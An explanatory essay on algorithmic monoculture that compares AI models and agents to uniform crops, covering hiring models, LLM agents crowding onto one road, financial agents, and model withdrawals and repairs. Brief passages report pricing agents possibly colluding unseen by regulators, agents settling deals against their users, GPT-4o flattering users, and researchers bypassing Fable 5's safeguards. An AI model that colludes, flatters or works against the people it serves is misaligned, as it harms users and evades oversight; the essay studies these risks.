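If both firms use the algorithm, one hires the top-ranked candidate and the other hires the second. Ana gets a job unless she ranks third, so her chance is 87.7 percent.

If both firms use private evaluators, the first hires Ana only 57.1 percent of the time. When it passes her over, the second firm evaluates her independently and prefers her to the other remaining candidate 73 percent of the time. Her chance of getting a job is 57.1 + 42.9 × 0.73 = 88.4 percent. With the shared algorithm, the second firm hires her in only 69 percent of the cases in which the first didn't, because it uses the same ranking that already placed her too low.

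Each firm still has a reason to choose the algorithm. The table gives a firm's own chance of hiring Ana:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each has a 43.9 percent chance instead of the 44.2 percent it would have if neither did. The pair would do best if only one firm adopted it (46.5 + 43.0 = 89.5 percent), but the other would then want to switch too.

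This loss occurs without any unexpected shock. The algorithm is as accurate as the firms thought, and nobody attacks it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it. They add that such a loss could be hard to notice because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

They proved that such cases exist under two fairly general conditions. A firm that hires second must prefer an independent ranking to an equally accurate copy of its competitor's, and it must prefer a less accurate competitor, who leaves better candidates behind. Suppose one firm uses the algorithm while the vendor gradually improves it. At first, the other firm prefers its own evaluator, but once the algorithm is nearly perfect, it prefers the algorithm too. At some point in between, it does equally well with either, but it would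 do better if both firms used their own evaluators, because its competitor would be less accurate. If the algorithm is slightly better than at that point, both firms adopt it and do worse than if both had used their own evaluators.

### How much can the firms lose?

In the example with Ana, the loss is tiny, and it occurs only if the algorithm is a little better than the evaluators. If the algorithm put her first more than about 62 percent of the time, sharing it would help both firms. If it put her first less than about 59 percent of the time, the firms wouldn't both adopt it.

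The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates worth between 0 and 1, each firm's average hire was worth about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with separate evaluators. Another example gave a loss of about 4 percent. Under Plackett-Luce, a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. But if bad hires can cost a firm more than they produce, sharing may leave the firms with an overall loss when separate evaluators could have given them a gain.

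They left open how bad the loss could get when no candidate has a negative value. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since answered this in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the original model.) When each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best assignment of rankings to firms. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms, as long as each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

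The proof starts with the candidate each firm would hire under the best assignment. If another firm has already hired that candidate, the firms as a group still get the benefit. If the candidate is still free, the firm could have switched rankings and hired someone at least as good on average, so the ranking it chose must serve it at least as well. One of these two sets of candidates, the hired or the free, must account for at least half of the best total, so the firms together get at least half of it. Losing the other half would be severe, but that is a worst case.

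### Fifty agents and two roads

AI agents can also crowd together because they respond to the same information in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents built on the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 mini a daily choice between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if every agent took it, so an even split gave each agent a 60-minute trip.

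When the agents got a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, they divided fairly evenly and averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road. Nearly every agent acted on the warning by avoiding that road, so the predicted switch didn't happen. About 96 percent of the agents used the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did, even over 100 days.

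Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, so the two habits roughly balanced. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. Someone who leaves such a choice to an agent could therefore do worse than someone who makes it themselves.

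Sameness alone didn't cause the crowding, since the same agents did well with the bare tip. The crowding also depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini crowded less when it reasoned before answering, but a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default setting even without the warning.

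Ezaki and colleagues found that giving identical agents different information could shorten the average trip. When 5 of 20 agents got the warning and the rest got the previous day's travel times, the average trip was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none got the warning and 95 when all did. The researchers didn't test groups that combined several models.

Crowding may also fade if the environment responds to it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which agents made extremely similar choices on the first day. Prices, capacities and ratings then changed in response, and whether the agents' choices stayed so similar depended on the market's institutions rather than on which models the agents used.

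### Does one algorithm shut people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning shared algorithms on the basis of a quick analogy with agriculture. Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model, which demonstrated harms of the practice he defends here.

The best-known objection is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, a candidate one firm rejects can't get a job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the firms are competing for the same people. Once the first firm hires its favorite, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, 10 people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

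The algorithm could still be biased and leave out everyone from one ethnic group. Using 90 algorithms seems safer because they are unlikely to all have the same bias. But with separate algorithms, a candidate can miss out even if no algorithm ranks them last. For example, if each firm hires only one person and has a different favorite, someone every firm ranks second gets no job.

Whether one algorithm or several is riskier for a group therefore depends on the algorithms available. If each puts some group at the very bottom, using only one guarantees that a whole group misses out. If none does, a single algorithm can't shut out a whole group, but a combination of several might.

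A single algorithm may also be easier to check for bias, because the hiring results follow directly from its ranking. With many algorithms, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the objection that sharing an algorithm gives candidates the wrong incentives. A shared algorithm may be easier to game, because candidates have a single target, but separate algorithms reward people who have the means to send out more applications.

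Data from real hiring add support to the worry about exclusion. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined employers that screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, Pymetrics. Fortune (2026) reported that 4 percent of people who applied to 10 such positions were rejected from all of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. An applicant would have to send 25 applications instead of 10 to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent.

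In an earlier study of 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the pattern of rejections did match what independent decisions would produce. But researchers had written those applications, and real applicants probably differ more in how suitable they are. That alone would make some people more likely to be rejected everywhere, so the shared vendor may not explain the whole difference between the studies.

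The Pymetrics data are also consistent with the point about the number of jobs. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, they consist of the algorithms' recommendations, so they don't show who eventually found work. If some applicants get no offers, others may get several and can accept only one, and the firms they turn down then go back to their lists of candidates. Still, applicants who are rejected repeatedly may have to search longer.

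The argument about jobs works because a firm has to fill its positions and each person can take only one. Hedden and Raghavan note that film award juries, by contrast, can all choose the same actor. Many uses of AI agents are like film awards in this way. If every bank's fraud detection agent wrongly flags the same customer, no bank has to accept her to fill a place.

### What separate algorithms do better

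Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm can waste information. Several independent evaluations contain more information than one, as the second look at Ana showed. The benefit of using several algorithms shrinks when they make similar mistakes, as models from different companies often do.

They consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose a job platform shows recruiters whichever candidates look best so far. If the first few recruiters happen to skip someone good, the platform stops showing her, and nobody discovers the mistake. With several platforms, she has several chances to get a better start.

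In a simplified version of this problem, users repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, always picking the one that has done better so far. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, given enough time, society is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better if all users share their results than if they are split into separate groups. Real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing some uncertain options. Employers also try less favored candidates without meaning to, because they can't all hire the same favorite. But in simulations of hiring, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one.

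Firms could share an algorithm and keep the benefit of separate ones by combining the separate algorithms into an ensemble, which might average their scores for each candidate. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms with an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. An ensemble lets every firm use all the evaluations, whereas a firm with its own algorithm uses only one.

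The closest equivalent in farming is a variety that combines several resistance genes. Such a variety can be uniform and still be hard for a pathogen to overcome.

An ensemble may not be practical, however, because someone has to collect and pay for every evaluation. If the evaluations come from human hiring managers, asking every manager about every candidate could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Similarly, a company that uses one AI model to save money would lose much of the saving if it consulted five models about each decision.

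### AI agents that manage money

Sameness could be especially costly in financial markets, because anyone who sells lowers the price for everyone else who wants to sell. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage people's savings. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their opinions to match measurements of real models. In the main scenario, the agents manage 5 percent of the market, and one provider's model serves about 80 percent of the clients.

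The agents' opinions were so similar that the population was equivalent to about two independent investors. Even so, when Kohli divided the clients equally among ten providers, the worst five-day market falls that the agents caused were about as large as before. Opinions about stocks mostly move money from one stock to another, which has little effect on the market as a whole.

The market-wide selling came mainly from automatic safety rules. Half of the agents sold some of their clients' stocks when prices became more volatile, and 30 percent halved their clients' holdings after a loss of more than 15 percent, so many agents sold at the same time. Agents from ten providers would still do so if they followed the same rules, much as corn hybrids with different nuclear genes all caught the blight because they shared T-cytoplasm. When Kohli varied the agents' thresholds, spread their trades over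 five days and limited how much they could trade at critical moments, the worst falls shrank by 63 percent.

Kohli concludes that concentration on one model drives crowding in individual stocks, meaning that many clients buy or sell the same shares at once. The simulation supports this less clearly than Kohli suggests. Splitting clients among ten providers reduced crowding by only about 1 percent in the main scenario, which could be chance, and by about 5 percent when agents acted more strongly on their opinions. Tailoring the agents' opinions more closely to each client reduced it by 10 to 15 percent. Similar opinions seem to cause crowding, but adding providers helps little if their models already tend to agree.

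Concentration mattered much more when false information affected only one provider. That provider's agents pushed the market down by about 1.05 percent if it served 80 percent of the clients, and by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. When the same false information reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2 to 1.3 percent however the clients were divided. Dividing clients among several providers therefore limits the damage from a failure at one of them, but doesn't help against a false report that they all accept.

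*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested the effect of shared misinformation on language models trading in a simulated market. The models normally helped stabilize the market by trading toward a stock's underlying value. When they all received the same misleading commentary, they traded against that value, and the market did worse than one with only uninformed traders.

### When sameness helps

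Identical agents are easier to predict and coordinate. A company that has tested one copy knows a good deal about how the others will respond, although a group can still behave in ways that a single agent doesn't. Copies can also agree without communicating, which would be useful if, for example, two agents had to save their work under the same file name.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* measured this by asking pairs to name something, such as a city or a color. Some pairs had to give the same answer and others had to give different ones, without communicating:

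| Pair | Gave the same answer when they had to match | Gave the same answer when they had to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 31% | 4% |

Copies of one model were the best at making the same choice and the worst at making different ones. A company might therefore want copies for work that depends on agreement, and different models for work such as searching for new ideas, where repeating another agent's choice wastes effort.

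The ability to coordinate without communicating could also work against people's interests. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* mentions collusion as one possible harm. The pricing agents of two competing shops might both settle on a high price, leaving no messages for a regulator to find. Agents could also fail the people they work for. If a buyer and a seller use agents built on the same model, the agents might settle on whatever price that model tends to choose, even if one of the users could have got a better deal.

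So far there is little evidence for this worry. The experiment showed that copies can coordinate when their instructions call for it, but didn't test whether they would do so against a user's wishes. On average, telling a model that it was paired with an identical copy instead of a person made little difference to the results. Copies therefore seem to match mainly because they have similar tendencies rather than because they treat one another as allies.

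## Can AI agents be repaired and diversified more easily than crops?

A company that hosts an AI model can usually repair it faster than farmers can replace a crop, because the company can change the model for all its users within hours. But this also means that a bad update or a government order can affect every user at once. Adding a second model is easier than breeding a second crop variety, but two AI products with different names may share a base model, a supplier or gaps in their training data.

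### How long the crops took to recover

| Crop and disease | Time until a good remedy was in wide use | What growers had at the start |
|---|---|---|
| US corn, blight of 1970 | 2 years | Resistant breeding lines, but little seed |
| Export bananas, race 1 | About 50 years | Cavendish, but no system for packing and shipping it |
| Potatoes, late blight | More than 40 years | No strongly resistant variety and no fungicide |
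| Cavendish bananas, tropical race 4 | More than 30 years so far | Partly resistant forms of Cavendish |

American corn recovered quickly because seed companies still had inbred lines with normal cytoplasm and only needed time to multiply the seed. Resistant seed was short in 1971, but good weather helped, and so did where farmers planted the seed. According to Bauer, areas that the blight had hit hard in 1970, such as Illinois and Indiana, planted a larger share of resistant seed than areas that had escaped. The worst blight of 1971 came in places with very little of the susceptible T-cytoplasm corn.

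Potato growers had no replacement variety to multiply and waited until late in the nineteenth century for copper-based fungicides. Banana companies had one, Cavendish, but put off the costly change for decades.

Fast recovery therefore required a resistant plant that growers had already tested, that suited their machinery and customers, and that they could multiply quickly.

Many corn breeders thought they had met these conditions by 1981, when Donald Duvick surveyed them. Only 5 percent considered genetic vulnerability a serious problem in corn, and 64 percent thought it wasn't. Duvick concluded that they trusted their ability to produce resistant varieties before farmers suffered badly. They replaced varieties often, watched for new diseases, kept many unreleased lines in reserve and could bring in seed from anywhere in the world.

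The National Research Council doubted that breeders in developing countries could respond as fast as American corn breeders did between 1970 and 1972. It estimated that a country would need 5 to 10 years to build a strong breeding program. A uniform crop is therefore more dangerous in a country without such a program, even if the plants and the pathogen are the same.

For a company that depends on AI agents, a tested replacement would be a second model that has already done the company's work with the company's tools. An account with another provider is a start, but, like knowing that the Cavendish banana exists, it doesn't show that the replacement will work.

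### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Most companies that use the largest models don't have the weights. They send requests over the internet to a provider, which runs the model on its own computers and can change it or switch it off.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the AI company had to switch off its two most advanced models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls, effective immediately, that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

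The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days.

Users had almost no warning. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* describes how the programmer Simon Willison logged one last successful request before the model stopped responding. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests to many models, told customers it didn't know if or when access would return.

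There is little evidence about how much work the recall disrupted. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that businesses had built on for a year would be a much harder test of how easily customers can switch.

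The withdrawal may have affected later choices more than it affected work in June. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI. These customers also couldn't easily judge the chance of another withdrawal. In October the government still hadn't published its framework for advanced models, and it was unclear which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

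For crops, the nearest equivalent would be a government that could remove every plant of one variety overnight. Using that power against race T in the spring of 1970 would have helped only if farmers had had something else to plant; otherwise, it would have caused the loss it was meant to prevent.

### A repair in under three weeks

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic could protect every Fable 5 user by installing the classifier on its own computers, whereas corn companies had to grow, ship and sell new seed.

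All users also got the side effects. The new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming.

It is also a repair aimed at one technique. Rice breeders in Asia made a series of such repairs against the brown planthopper, an insect that feeds on rice. They released a variety with one resistance gene, then varieties with a second gene when the insects adapted, and later varieties with a third. Each gave some relief, but new forms of the insect soon appeared. Anthropic also expects people to keep finding ways around its safeguards, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant. AI companies can make repairs much faster than rice breeders could, but attackers can also look for new weaknesses much faster than insects can evolve.

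### Faulty updates and downloaded models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. The company's measurements before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after releasing it.

Reversing a faulty update doesn't always fix the systems it broke. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers that ran its software, and by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. AI agents could cause a similar problem if a company relied on them to install its updates or restart its systems.

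Providers can limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a small share of users first, much as a careful farmer tries a new variety on a few acres. This works best for faults that show up quickly. It also makes everyone else wait, which matters if the update fixes a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they can't take back those copies or force their owners to install a repair. A company with its own copy is safe from a sudden withdrawal or a bad update, but it has to learn about new weaknesses and fix them itself. Some owners won't, so a known weakness can survive for years in old copies. Similarly, Indian farmers kept planting the wheat variety Sonalika over vast areas because it ripened early and its grain was a desirable color, although experts had stopped recommending it due to its susceptibility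 to leaf rust.

A business could use a hosted model for most of its work and keep a downloaded one in reserve. The reserve model would probably be less capable, and the business would need computers to run it, but neither a provider nor a government could switch it off remotely.

### One well-defended system or several?

Computer security experts have argued about monoculture since at least 2003, when Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity*. Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of desktop computers, so one flaw could let an attack spread to nearly all of them. Geer and his colleagues also blamed Microsoft for making it hard for customers to switch to another system. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

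A limit of half wouldn't stop a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. One infected computer can try to infect thousands of others, so a worm's R0 may be far above 2, and the worm would still reach nearly all of the vulnerable half. The other half would keep working, which might be enough to run a telephone network or a hospital.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, disputed the usual view in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They pointed out that some attackers exploit a poor setup rather than flaws in the software, and experts can more easily work out one good setup and install it everywhere than do so for many different systems. Other attackers abuse trust, for instance by tricking someone into giving away a password, and using a different operating system does little to prevent that.

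Birman and Schneider recommended artificial diversity to protect against flaws in the software itself. A computer can arrange a program differently in memory each time it loads the program. The program does the same job, but an attack that depends on finding a certain item in a certain place will usually fail. They considered a monoculture that used such methods a sensible defense.

Much of this argument applies to agents. Many of the worst risks come from an agent's setup, such as permission to delete files or send money, and a company can review one standard setup more thoroughly than twenty improvised ones. Artificial diversity is harder to reproduce in agents, because rearranging a model's weights in memory wouldn't change its responses, and the easy ways of varying those responses, such as different prompts or a higher temperature, leave many shared errors in place.

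Which side is right for a given company also depends on what it is afraid of. Suppose it can run its agents on three models, each with a 10 percent chance of having a serious flaw that attackers find this year. Or it can use one model and spend all its security budget on that, which lowers the chance to 4 percent. If the three models fail independently, the risks are:

| | Three models | One well-defended model |
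|---|---|---|
| Attackers can get into at least one model | 27.1% | 4% |
| Attackers can get into all the company's models | 0.1% | 4% |

If all of a company's agents can open the same customer records, using one model is much safer than using three, because attackers need to find a weakness in only one model to reach the records. If the company mainly fears that all its agents will fail at the same time, it should prefer three models. It could also use three models and give each access to only part of the records, so that one break-in exposes less.

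### Remedies from farming and what they cost

| In farming | With AI agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a mixture of varieties | Use several base models | Testing and maintaining each one |
| Combine resistance genes in one variety | Put several safeguards around one model | More harmless requests blocked |
| Store seeds of old and wild plants | Keep older or unusual models | Making them usable again |
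| Survey which varieties farmers plant | Record which models do which work | Keeping the record complete |

Variety mixtures have cut crop disease by about half on average, and breeders can usually make them from existing varieties. The difficulty often comes after harvest. The National Research Council notes that processors may not accept mixed grain, and gives wheat as the main example. Companies can likewise choose among existing AI models, but most of the expense comes later, in testing. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so staff have to test each task on each model and retest whenever a provider changes something.

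Farmers can also vary a crop over time. In parts of Thailand they grew traditional rice in one season and high-yielding varieties in another, and the Council knew of no serious epidemics there. A company could give some of its routine work to a second model every week. This would show whether the second model still works as a replacement, though it wouldn't make the two models' errors any more independent.

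Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, uses classifiers to check its inputs and outputs, and later looks for patterns of misuse. It expects each of these defenses to fail sometimes but considers the model very difficult to misuse when they work together. To leave a margin for error, it sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless.

Anthropic reduces this drawback by usually having an older model answer when the classifiers block a request. It labels the response with that model's name. The classifiers also check files, search results and the agent's memory, so they may catch a harmful instruction that another agent left there. But if a company builds its safeguards from the same base model as its agents, the safeguards may miss the same things the agents do.

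Governments and research centers keep seed banks of old varieties and wild plants in case breeders need their genes. Breeders complain that the collections often come with too little information, so they have to screen large numbers of samples almost blindly. They also need repeated crosses with modern lines to remove a sample's unwanted genes. A bank's contents may reflect where collectors happened to travel more than how varied the species is.

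AI models are easier to store than seeds, because copies of the weights don't age the way seeds do. Putting an old model back to work is harder, since it may lack abilities that today's agents need, and its own weaknesses may be widely known. As with seeds, a record of what each model is good and bad at would make an archive much more useful.

American bean growers had a good survey of their crop's genetic uniformity and still suffered an epidemic. In 1972 a national report warned that much of the country's dry bean crop had a dangerously narrow genetic base. Adams, one of its contributors, then compared varieties on 36 traits and combined their similarity with the area each covered in each state. In 1977 he concluded that pinto beans were at the highest risk and that Colorado and Wyoming were the states in the greatest danger.

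Rust, a fungal disease, struck the pinto fields of Colorado and Wyoming within five growing seasons. Yields in the region fell by 25 to 50 percent in 1981 and 1982. Most pinto growers had kept planting susceptible varieties until then, despite the warning. One correct forecast doesn't prove that the method works in general. After the epidemic, researchers tested more than 1,100 bean samples and bred lines that resist 33 races of the fungus. Several years later, susceptible varieties still covered 40 percent of the pinto land in some areas.

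Such surveys became harder once the Department of Agriculture stopped recording the area of each variety, and the public figures on AI agents are no better. But a company can list its own agents, the base model behind each, and the replacement it would use. The list would cost little, but the bean example suggests that someone also needs the authority and money to act on it.

### False diversity

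The number of wheat varieties that American farmers grew rose by more than 60 percent between 1969 and 1984. Yet researchers traced the pedigrees of all 400 US winter wheats to only 74 ancestors, and most of the wheats' genes came from a few varieties that predate 1919. Many corn hybrids that companies sold under different names also depended on a few closely related inbred lines.

Shared ancestry can show where to look for a weakness that varieties have in common, but only testing can show whether there is one. In 1983 and 1984, 38 percent of the female parents that rice breeders used worldwide traced back through their mothers to one variety, Cina, so they had the same cytoplasm. This was worryingly similar to American corn in 1970, but as of 1993, nobody had reported any weakness in Cina's cytoplasm.

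Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June, have different names but the same underlying model. The main difference is that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but a business that bought it from all three would still have depended on one model and lost it on June 12.

Agents with diverse weights can also depend on a single connection. A business might choose three unrelated models but reach them all through one company's service, so that a fault there cuts off all three.

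The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland warned about this kind of hidden dependence in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) summarizes their finding that companies with several AI providers may still suffer simultaneous failures, because the systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. The university's announcement of the research, *AI Resilience* (2026), adds that failures could spread through whole industries. This especially matters to insurers, because they can spread the cost of separate accidents among their customers but may struggle to pay if everyone files a claim at once.

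This is broader than the Gradient Institute's warning about agents that share one base model. A company that wants real diversity would need to check at least the base model, the training data, the cloud service and any rules it gives all its agents. If removing every shared dependence costs too much, it can still decide which ones would do the most damage if they failed and prepare replacements for those.

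### What retraining can and can't correct

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when developers can get independent models by training several on the same data. It studies programs that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The goal is to have several programs that are each accurate and rarely all wrong about the same person.

They distinguished two sources of error. One is an unlucky random choice in training, such as the starting weights. The other is a data sample that happens to lack the examples a program needs.

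Suppose a program has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about a certain applicant. If that risk comes entirely from random choices made in training, five programs trained separately on the same data will all be wrong only 0.03 percent of the time (0.2 to the fifth power). If it comes entirely from the data, all five will be wrong 20 percent of the time, because programs trained on the same sample will make the same error.

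Cohen and colleagues proved that retraining on the same data helps if the training method is "replicable", meaning that it usually produces exactly the same program from different samples as long as its random choices stay the same. Most of the program's avoidable mistakes must then come from the random choices, and each new run makes new ones. The chance that every program is wrong therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

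They also proved a limit. Imagine a group of creditworthy applicants who make up one in 1,000 of the population and look different from everyone else the bank lends to. A sample of n people contains nobody from this group with probability:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 1,000 people in the sample, that is about 37 percent. Programs trained on such a sample have no evidence that these applicants are creditworthy. They also can't approve everyone unfamiliar, because they would then make too many mistakes about other people. In the cases Cohen and colleagues analyzed, all the programs reject the missing group at least half the time.

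The bank can solve this with more data, but not with more programs. It would need data on about 4,600 people to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1 percent, and about 13,800 to reduce it to one in a million. In general, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ can require an amount of data proportional to log(1/γ). This is fairly easy if the bank can keep sampling at random, but much harder if nobody has records on the group or if the bank's way of collecting data excludes it entirely.

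The proofs don't directly cover large language models, and few developers could afford to train a large base model five times. Still, the proofs give a reason to expect that companies training their models separately on much the same text will remove some shared errors, but not those caused by gaps in the text.

Breeders have the same problem when none of their own lines resists a new disease. Crossing those lines only recombines the same genes, so breeders have to look for resistance elsewhere. The pinto bean breeders found much of the resistance they needed in Latin American beans.
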